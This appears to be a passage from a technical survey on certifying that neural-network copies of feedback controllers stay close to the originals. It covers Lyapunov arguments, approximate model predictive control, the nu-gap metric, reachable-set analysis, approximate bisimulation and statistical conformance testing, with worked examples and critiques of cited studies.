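Most proofs that a controller works establish ordinary stability, usually with a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step of the loop. It measures how far one trajectory is from the target, whereas incremental stability concerns the distance between two trajectories.

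A function that decreases at every step does not prove stability unless it also meets the rest of the definition. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) give an example in which a computer search over states between −0.5 and 0.5 finds a decreasing function for the unstable loop x(t+1) = 2x(t). The function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step from a nonzero state in that range, but only because it is highest at the target and the state is moving away from it. Current methods therefore also look for a level γ such that all states with V below γ lie inside the searched region and the target is one of them. A trajectory that starts below that level cannot leave the region.

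If the original loop has a Lyapunov function V, then V also decreases in the copy's loop at every state where the original's decrease is larger than the effect of an output error of ε. The copy's loop is therefore practically stable, as in the lemma by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues. Both loops end up near the target, and so near each other, but they may be far apart on the way.

For example, a controller can turn a boat to face north by setting its turning rate to K₁(θ) = −sin θ, where θ is the boat's heading measured clockwise from north. Under K₁, the function 1 − cos θ decreases over time at every heading except due north and due south, so the boat turns north from every heading except exactly south. The copy returns K₁(θ) + 0.01. If the boat starts at 179.9 degrees, just east of south, the original turns it through east. K₁ is −0.0017 at that heading, so the copy's output is positive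 and it turns the boat through west. At one moment the two boats face in opposite directions, although both finish within 0.6 degrees of north.

A small enough ε keeps the boats' headings close from this start. More generally, if the plant and the original controller are Lipschitz, and all starts lie in a closed and bounded set from which the original loop settles, then a small enough ε ensures that both loops reach the neighbourhood of the target within some fixed time. The finite-horizon bound limits their divergence until then. However, that bound can grow exponentially over the settling time, so the required ε may be too small to achieve. For the boat, no single ε works for all starts near south.

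The kind of stability the owner needs depends on how the copy will be used. If the copy only has to bring the state close to the target within certain limits, a Lyapunov argument is enough. If the owner wants to reuse a prediction of where the plant will be at each moment, for example to keep two aircraft apart, the argument has to bound the distance between the plant's trajectories under the original network and under the copy.

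### Predictive control with a tolerated error

Engineers can also design the original controller to withstand the copy's errors. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) did this for model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of commands at every step and uses only the first. They chose a tolerance η and designed an MPC that keeps the system stable and within its limits even if every command is wrong by up to η. Then they trained a network to match this controller's commands to within η.

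Their design assumes that some feedback law could steer a displaced state back towards any planned trajectory, at least for small displacements. This is weaker than requiring the MPC loop to be incrementally stable, because the feedback law only has to exist. Under that law, a weighted squared distance between the displaced and the planned state shrinks by a factor ρ at each step. The planner then tightens its limits on the state it predicts k steps ahead by a fraction proportional to

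η·(1 − √ρ^k)/(1 − √ρ).

This is the same geometric series as in the divergence bound, with √ρ in place of ρ because ρ applies to a squared distance.

The test case was a simulated chemical reactor at a steady state that is unstable without control. Here ρ was 0.9913 and η was 0.0051, about a quarter of one percent of the coolant flow's range. The controller planned 180 steps ahead, and the limits it used at the end of the plan were about 27 percent tighter than the real ones. By the same formula, four times the tolerance would leave no permitted states at the end of the plan.

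According to Hertneck and colleagues, an older design that tightens the limits using Lipschitz constants would tolerate an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on this reactor, which no network could be trained to achieve. A contraction factor can therefore make a large difference in practice, even when it is as close to 1 as 0.9913.

The network had a first layer of two units followed by two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, and it learned from 1.6 million samples. The researchers simulated 34,980 runs from random starting states with the network in control, and compared its output with the MPC's at every state until the run came close to the target. This measured the error on the states the network itself reached, as the first row of the table requires. The error stayed within η throughout 99.87 percent of the runs. A statistical inequality then gives 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of random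 starts lead to a stable run within the limits.

About 45 runs exceeded the tolerance at some point. They may well have been stable too, but the theorem does not cover them. The guarantee also does not identify which starting states might fail, which matters if the reactor often starts in the same state. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. The resulting network needed 3 milliseconds per command, while solving the MPC problem took 0.71 seconds.

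### Exact worst-case errors

For linear plants, Fabiani and Goulart's method computes the largest output difference between a ReLU network and an MPC exactly, so a certificate need not rely on sampling. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* uses the MPC's optimal cost as the Lyapunov function. If the largest difference is below a threshold, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target without violating its limits.

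Near the target, the MPC acts as a fixed linear controller. If the first test shows that the state reaches this region, and a second test shows that the output difference there has a small enough Lipschitz constant, the state converges to the target itself. The researchers tried both tests on six configurations of two to four masses connected to each other and to walls by springs and dampers.

| Case | Largest output error | Tolerated | Lipschitz constant of the error near the target | Tolerated |
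|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All six networks pass the first test, but this plant makes the test easy. The dampers bring the masses to rest without any control, and each command must lie between −1 and 1. A controller that always returned 0 would differ from the MPC by at most 1, so it would pass the first test in cases a and b. The thresholds also come from a setting that tolerates a larger error but guarantees only extremely slow convergence. They are not comparable with the 0.0051 for the unstable reactor.

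The second test is harder to pass, and the networks in cases c and f fail it. Yet across 1,000 simulated starts, even these two produced almost the same trajectories as the MPC. The tests are sufficient conditions, so failing one does not show that a loop is unstable.

Calculating the largest output error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on networks with at most 73 units. The calculation also returns the state where the error is largest, which the owner can add to the training data before retraining. Clipping the network's commands to the permitted range does not increase the largest error, because the MPC's commands are already within that range. For the uncertain plants in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, a small enough error guarantees that every trajectory eventually enters a bounded region and stays there.

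### Certificates that do without incremental stability

The lemma of Ferlez and Shoukry needs no contraction factor, because it restarts the comparison at the copy's current state in each sampling period. The copy must still stay inside the region where the controllers are close, so the lemma requires the original controller to take any state within δ of the region's edge to a point more than δ inside the region by the end of the period. The copy ends the period within δ of that point, so it is still in the region and the comparison can restart.

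In the heated room example, the original thermostat meets this condition with δ = 1 on a region from 15 to 25 °C, since one step takes 15 °C to 18 °C and 25 °C to 22 °C. On a region that ends at 20 °C, the thermostat fails the condition for every δ, because a room just below 20 °C stays just below 20 °C. Checking the condition would have shown that the recorded temperatures were not a suitable region for the comparison.

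Similar reasoning applies when the error is in a model of the plant. In *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian*, Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung (2026) compute a controller from a plant model learned by neural networks. They derive conditions under which bounded model errors lead to a bounded tracking error, and test the method on an electric motor. They assume that the training data cover the operating region well enough, an assumption much like the second premise of the divergence bound.

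In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) search for a Lyapunov function of the network's own loop instead of comparing the network with an original. They describe each ReLU unit, with input z and output y, exactly by the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. A solver then looks for a function that decreases at every step these conditions allow. The method requires a plant with polynomial dynamics, and deciding stability in general is NP-hard even for a loop with a single neuron.

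A Lyapunov function found this way proves that the copy works but does not bound its divergence from the original. Some related methods search for incremental Lyapunov functions, which measure the distance between two trajectories. If such a search finds one for the copy's loop, with constants C and ρ, closeness on the original's recorded states is enough to bound the divergence.

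## Comparing controllers by the behaviour of the loop

### Different outputs, same trajectories

Two controllers can fail an output comparison badly and still control the plant identically. Suppose the heated room has two heaters, so that

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t).

One controller applies the original thermostat's rule to the first heater and leaves the second off, while another applies the rule to the second heater and leaves the first off. At 15 °C their outputs are (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5), but the room receives the same total heat under either controller, so its temperature is the same at every step. If the second heater can also cool, a third controller could return (104.5, −100) at 15 °C and the room would still warm to 18 °C.

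In a linear plant x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), a difference between two controllers' outputs has no effect on the state if B maps it to zero. For example, if an aircraft can roll with either of two pairs of control surfaces, different commands can produce the same roll. Large differences can also disappear before they reach the plant. A valve that is fully open at a command of 1 responds the same way to 5 and 500. Similarly, the nuPlan simulator never used the part of the driving plan that PDM-Hybrid changed.

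Output closeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for two loops to stay close. Comparing the next states f(x, K₁(x)) and f(x, K₂(x)) instead would ignore output differences that cancel, but it would still cover only one step from a shared state. It would also miss differences in energy use, since a controller that heats and cools at once wastes a lot of energy but can reach the same next state as one that does neither.

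### The gap between linear systems

Control theorists faced a similar problem when they asked how wrong a plant model can be before a controller designed for it fails. In 1980 Zames and El-Sakkary proposed the gap metric, which measures the distance between two linear systems by how they behave in a feedback loop.

The metric describes a system by its graph, the set of all finite-energy pairs of input and output signals that fit the system. A pair has finite energy if its squared size adds up to a finite total over time. The gap between two systems is the largest distance from a pair with total energy 1 in either graph to the nearest pair in the other, and it lies between 0 and 1.

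For a system that only multiplies its input by a number k, the graph is essentially a line of slope k. The gap between two such systems is the sine of the angle between their lines,

|k₁ − k₂| / √((1 + k₁²)(1 + k₂²)).

This gives 0.71 for gains of 0 and 1, but only 0.005 for gains of 100 and 200, because feedback makes the second pair's outputs nearly equal. If the input is the target minus the output and the target is 1, gains of 0 and 1 produce outputs of 0 and 0.5, while gains of 100 and 200 produce 0.990 and 0.995.

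Vinnicombe's ν-gap, from the early 1990s, is easier to calculate than the gap and never larger. It uses the frequency response P(iω), a complex number that gives how much a system scales and delays a sine wave of frequency ω. For systems with one input and one output, the formula above applies at each frequency, with P₁(iω) and P₂(iω) in place of k₁ and k₂. The ν-gap is the largest value over all frequencies, provided that a curve derived from the two responses circles the origin the required number of times. Otherwise, the ν-gap is 1.

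A stable loop with plant P and controller C has a stability margin b, the smallest value over all frequencies of

|1 + P·C| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |C|²)).

The controller also stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from P is smaller than b.

#### Two textbook pairs

Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* illustrates the metric with two pairs of plants. Both pairs include the plant dy/dt = −y + 100u, whose transfer function is 100/(s + 1). The other plant in the first pair is the same except for two extra lags of 0.025 time units each, and the other plant in the second pair is dy/dt = y + 100u, which is unstable without control. The feedback is u = r − y, where r is the target.

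| Second plant | Compared without feedback | Compared with feedback | ν-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | Outputs differ by at most 4.5 on the way to 100 | One loop is stable, the other unstable | 0.89 |
| 100/(s − 1) | One output levels off at 100, the other grows without limit | Outputs differ by at most 0.02 | 0.02 |

The table compares responses to a constant input of 1 without feedback, and to a constant target of 1 with it.

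In the second pair, feedback turns the plants into dy/dt = −101y + 100r and dy/dt = −99y + 100r, so for r = 1 the outputs settle at 0.990 and 1.010. In the first pair, the loop with the extra lags oscillates about seven times per time unit, and each swing is about 23 percent larger than the one before. That loop would be stable if the gain were below about 84 instead of 100, so the short lags destabilise it only because the feedback is strong.

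The original loop's margin is 0.71. The ν-gap of 0.02 is well below it, which guarantees that the feedback also stabilises 100/(s − 1). The ν-gap of 0.89 is above the margin, so stability is not guaranteed for the plant with the extra lags. A ν-gap above the margin does not by itself prove instability.

#### From plants to controllers

The formula for b is symmetric in the plant and the controller, so engineers can use the same test to compare two controllers for one plant. On the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), the controller −0.7x gives a margin of 0.40. Adding the ripple 0.01·sin(100x) changes the controller's slope at the target from −0.7 to 0.3, which makes the target unstable. The ν-gap between linear controllers with these slopes is 0.78, which exceeds the margin, so the test gives no guarantee. For slopes of −0.7 and −0.6, the ν-gap is 0.07, so the test guarantees stability.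 Starting from −0.7, the test guarantees stability for slopes between −1.64 and −0.2, while the loop is stable for slopes between −2.2 and −0.2.

That calculation replaces each controller with its slope at the target, so it covers only small deviations. The metric cannot be applied directly to a whole neural network because a nonlinear system has no single frequency response. Its response to a sine wave depends on the wave's size and on the state around which the system oscillates. Georgiou and Smith extended the gap to nonlinear systems in 1997, but calculating it requires finding a worst case over whole signals, and there is no routine method for this like a frequency sweep.

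For linear controllers, the calculation is quick even with many state variables. It needs little knowledge of the plant, since an engineer can estimate b from measured frequency responses. It guarantees stability and bounds the loss of margin but does not give the distance between two trajectories.

### Both loops as one system

A more direct method treats the two loops as a single system with the state (x₁, x₂). At each step, this joint system moves to

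(f(x₁, K₁(x₁)), f(x₂, K₂(x₂))).

Every run starts with x₁ = x₂. The largest value of ‖x₂ − x₁‖ in the joint reachable set at step t bounds the divergence at that step for every starting state in the analysis.

Analysing the two systems as a pair can bound their difference much more tightly than analysing each separately. Suppose the two heated rooms start at the same temperature, between 15 and 17 °C. After one step, the first is between 18.0 and 18.8 °C and the second between 18.1 and 18.9 °C. Subtracting the first range from the second gives a difference anywhere from −0.7 to 0.9 degrees, while the joint analysis gives exactly 0.1 degrees for every start. Differential verification gains precision in the same way.

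Joint analysis also accounts for the direction of the feedback, which the bound from (L, ε)-conformance does not. But it requires a full model of the plant and passing sets through both networks at every step. The number of state variables can double, and the overestimation at each step carries over to the next. These difficulties currently restrict it to fairly small plants and networks and to a limited number of steps.

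#### The keep-close approach

One variant tracks only the difference between the loops. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) compares a network's loop with a reference loop that has a trusted controller and a linear plant. The real plant may differ from the linear one by a bounded uncertainty, such as a delay or a nonlinear force. Both loops start from the same state, so the difference between them starts at zero.

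They split the difference between the two controllers' outputs into the network's reaction to the gap between the loops and the network's training error on the reference loop's states. The range of the network's slopes limits the first part. A solver then looks for a function similar to a Lyapunov function that proves a bound of the form

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ·√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²),

where y is the output of the network's loop, ŷ is that of the reference loop, and the norm adds up squared values over the whole run. It follows that ‖y − ŷ‖ is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times ‖ŷ‖.

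For a simulated robot arm with one joint, γ was 0.057, so the total difference is at most 12 percent of the reference output. The ratio that γ bounds reached about 0.045 and 0.051 in two simulated runs. For a planetary lander controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 units, the bounds were 10 to 20 percent for the three position coordinates and 1 to 2.5 percent for the velocities.

These figures are better treated as an illustration than as certificates. Zenati and colleagues read the limit on the arm's training error, 0.2, from a graph instead of proving it. A relative bound also requires the training error to be zero whenever the reference output is zero, which a constant limit of 0.2 does not ensure. A coefficient also changes from 10 to 9 when they rewrite the arm's equation, so the result may not apply exactly to the original arm.

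A bound on the total difference over a run also permits a large difference for a short time. The paper has a second theorem for the largest difference at any moment, but the software used in the tests could not calculate it. A relative bound may not be enough for the lander, because one coordinate starts more than 5,600 metres from zero and a bound of 10 percent can permit an error of hundreds of metres. The paper states that two simulated runs stayed within the bounds, although one is captioned as a failed landing.

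The method covers a family of plants, but it needs a linear model and reliable limits on everything the model leaves out. The network's size matters little once the range of its slopes is known. But the method describes that range by its corners, and the number of corners doubles with each additional slope. The lander's network has six inputs and three outputs, which gives 18 slopes and up to 262,144 corners.

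### The output difference as a disturbance

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao describe a method that needs less computation and analyses only one loop. They train a smaller version of the large network that controls the plant, and use it only in the proof. A verification tool bounds the largest difference ρ between the two networks' outputs on the same input. The reachable-set analysis then uses the small network, and at every step it enlarges the set of possible outputs by enough to include the large network's output.

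The test case was a car with adaptive cruise control, following another car that brakes. The original network had five hidden layers of 20 units, and its replacement had two layers of 5. With ρ = 1.0234, the calculation covered three seconds of driving, or 300 control steps. It took 12.4 seconds with the original network and 1.1 seconds with the small one. Finding ρ takes additional time and requires the tool to analyse both networks together, but only once instead of 300 times.

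The published algorithm enlarges the small network's output set by ρ/2, but it should enlarge it by ρ. If the small network always returned 0 and the large one always returned 1, ρ would be 1, but the enlarged set would extend only from −0.5 to 0.5 and would not contain 1. In the cruise-control example, the published set for the small network does enclose the set for the large one, but enlarging by ρ/2 does not guarantee this in other cases.

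With the full radius, the estimate would still be useful over such a short period. A constant error of 1.0234 in the commanded acceleration moves the car by about 3 metres in three seconds, and the cars start at least 83 metres apart. Over 30 seconds, the same error could move the car by hundreds of metres unless the network corrected for it. A long analysis therefore depends on how accurately the tool follows the network's corrections.

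#### Every replacement within the tolerance

Xiang and Shao apply the method to one pair of networks, but it covers every controller whose outputs stay within ρ of the analysed network's, because the analysis allows any disturbance of size up to ρ at each step, however it is generated. This includes controllers that have a memory, choose their outputs at random, or were designed by an adversary to do as much harm as possible within that tolerance.

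Suppose the disturbance in the heated room can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 degrees. If the room starts at 15 °C, its temperature is between 17.9 and 18.1 °C after one step, between 19.06 and 19.34 °C after two, and between 19.524 and 19.836 °C after three. The thermostat that always supplies 0.1 degrees more produces exactly the upper limits, so it is one of the worst replacements within the tolerance.

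An owner who retrains a controller every month can therefore do the reachable-set analysis once and then check only the output difference, as long as the networks are close at every state in the calculated sets. The published algorithm does not check that the inputs stay within the region for which ρ was calculated, so the owner has to add that check.

The analysis is conservative. A loop may be safe with the actual replacement, whose errors partly cancel, but fail the analysis because another replacement within the tolerance would be unsafe. A larger tolerance covers more networks but makes such failures more likely. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) describes the same trade-off for plant models. A model that permits all kinds of behaviour agrees with a wide range of observations but is not very useful for verification.

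Like joint analysis, this method needs a model of the plant and covers a limited number of steps. It bounds the divergence directly when both loops start from the same known state, because both trajectories then lie inside the calculated sets. If the analysis covers many starting states at once, the sets also include the spread between those states, so their width overestimates the divergence.

### Approximate bisimulation

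Approximate bisimulation, which Girard and Pappas developed in the 2000s, can bound the divergence for all time. It uses a relation R, a set of pairs that each contain one state of the first system and one of the second. R has precision δ if it meets two conditions:

- The two states in every pair are within δ of each other.
- From any pair, whenever either system makes a move, the other can make a move that leads to another pair in R.

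A closed loop with a fixed controller and no outside disturbance has only one possible next state from each state. The second condition then requires that whenever the current states of the two loops form a pair in R, their next states do too. If the starting states form a pair in R, so do the states after every step, and the trajectories therefore always stay within δ of each other.

For the two thermostats, let R contain every pair in which the second room is between 0 and 1/6 of a degree warmer than the first. If the current difference d is in this range, the next difference, 0.4d + 0.1, is too. The loops are therefore approximately bisimilar with a precision of 1/6. This precision differs from the ε of the controllers, whose outputs differ by 0.1 at equal temperatures.

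The relation also gives the right answer for the room with two heaters. R can consist of only pairs of equal temperatures, so its precision is 0 even though the outputs are 4.5 degrees apart at 15 °C. For the plant with two valleys, no relation with a precision of 2 or less can contain the pair (0, 0), because the loops that start there end slightly more than 2 apart.

Finding R is the hard part. One way is to look for a function of both states that is never smaller than the distance between them and never rises above δ once it is below δ. This is much like searching for a Lyapunov function, but with twice as many variables, and it requires a model of the plant. For many loops, the bound from incremental stability gives such a relation. But R only has to contain pairs of states that the loops can reach from equal starts, so it may exist even when the original loop is not incrementally stable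 everywhere.

Rausch and Oehlerking recommend choosing a relation between two systems that is permissive enough to relate many systems and strong enough to transfer the properties of interest. Approximate bisimulation is a relatively strong relation that transfers safety proofs, with a margin of δ, and timing requirements. If the first room is within 1 degree of its target from the third step on, the second is within 1 + δ degrees of that target from the same step on.

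#### The same name for output closeness

The term also has a weaker meaning. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) calls two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε on equal inputs. This definition includes no plant or next state, so it is the same as ε-closeness.

Chen, Mo and colleagues, in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, use the same definition. They look for inputs where a compressed network differs most from the original, correct the training data there and retrain the network. On a small network with random weights, this reduced the largest output difference from 0.107 to 0.069. They did not test a closed loop, but the technique could still help the disturbance method, because a smaller output difference means less enlargement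 at every step.

### Comparing samples of runs

Without a usable model of the plant, we have to run both loops many times and compare the results. Rausch and Oehlerking point out that a single sampled run can disprove conformance between two systems, but a finite number of tests usually cannot prove it. We can at least use a statistical test to quantify our confidence in the conclusion.

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) used such a test on a simulated lane-keeping system to compare an MPC with neural networks that had learned to imitate it. In each run, the car drove at 15 metres per second, starting from a random position, angle and speed of rotation. The researchers recorded how long it took to come within a set distance of the lane's centre.

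Two controllers conform with tolerance c if the shares of their runs that have reached the centre by time τ differ by less than c for every τ. The test draws new runs until it can decide with the required confidence, so it needs the most runs when the true difference is near the tolerance. One comparison with a tolerance of 0.40 took about 10,000 samples at 99 percent confidence, because the measured difference, 0.36, was close to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, about 130 samples were enough to reject conformance.

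The network with 30 units per layer failed at every tolerance, with a measured difference close to 1. The network with 45 units passed at 0.40 and failed at 0.25 and below. In separate samples of 200 runs per controller, the differences from the MPC were 0.31 for networks with 45 and 60 units per layer and 0.35 for one with 300.

Wang and colleagues conclude that, judged by settling time, a sufficiently large network can replace the MPC. Their figures support this only for a very loose tolerance. A difference of 0.31 could mean that, at some moment, 80 percent of the MPC's runs have reached the centre but only 49 percent of the network's have. They attribute the slightly worse result for 300 units to overfitting, but with 200 runs each, chance alone could explain the change from 0.31 to 0.35.

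The test also counts a run as settled as soon as the car first comes close enough to the centre, even if the car then swings across the lane and out again. A stricter formula would require the car to stay near the centre.

#### Distributions and individual runs

Two controllers can have the same distribution of settling times even when their trajectories end far apart. In the plant with two valleys, suppose one controller brings every start to the right valley and the other brings every start to the left. If the starts are spread evenly around the ridge and the controllers mirror each other, their settling times have the same distribution, but the two runs from any start end about 2 apart.

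To estimate the divergence, we run both loops from the same start, with the same outside disturbances, and record the largest distance between them. If this distance stays within a tolerance in 3,000 independent pairs of runs, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 would exceed it. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the plant. But the result applies only to runs of the tested length and starts drawn in the same way, and random testing can miss rare failures, as it did with many of the ACAS Xu collisions.

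Sampling can also check the plant models that the other methods use. Wang and colleagues compared a detailed simulation of a Toyota engine with a simplified model that earlier researchers had built for formal verification. They measured how long the air-fuel ratio took to reach its working range. The measured difference between the two distributions of these times was 1, the largest possible value, and between 8 and 39 samples were enough to reject conformance. A correct proof based on the simplified model could therefore give the wrong timing for the detailed one. Rausch and Oehlerking note that showing a model fits a real machine ultimately depends on observing the machine, so it requires testing and cannot be done by formal proof.
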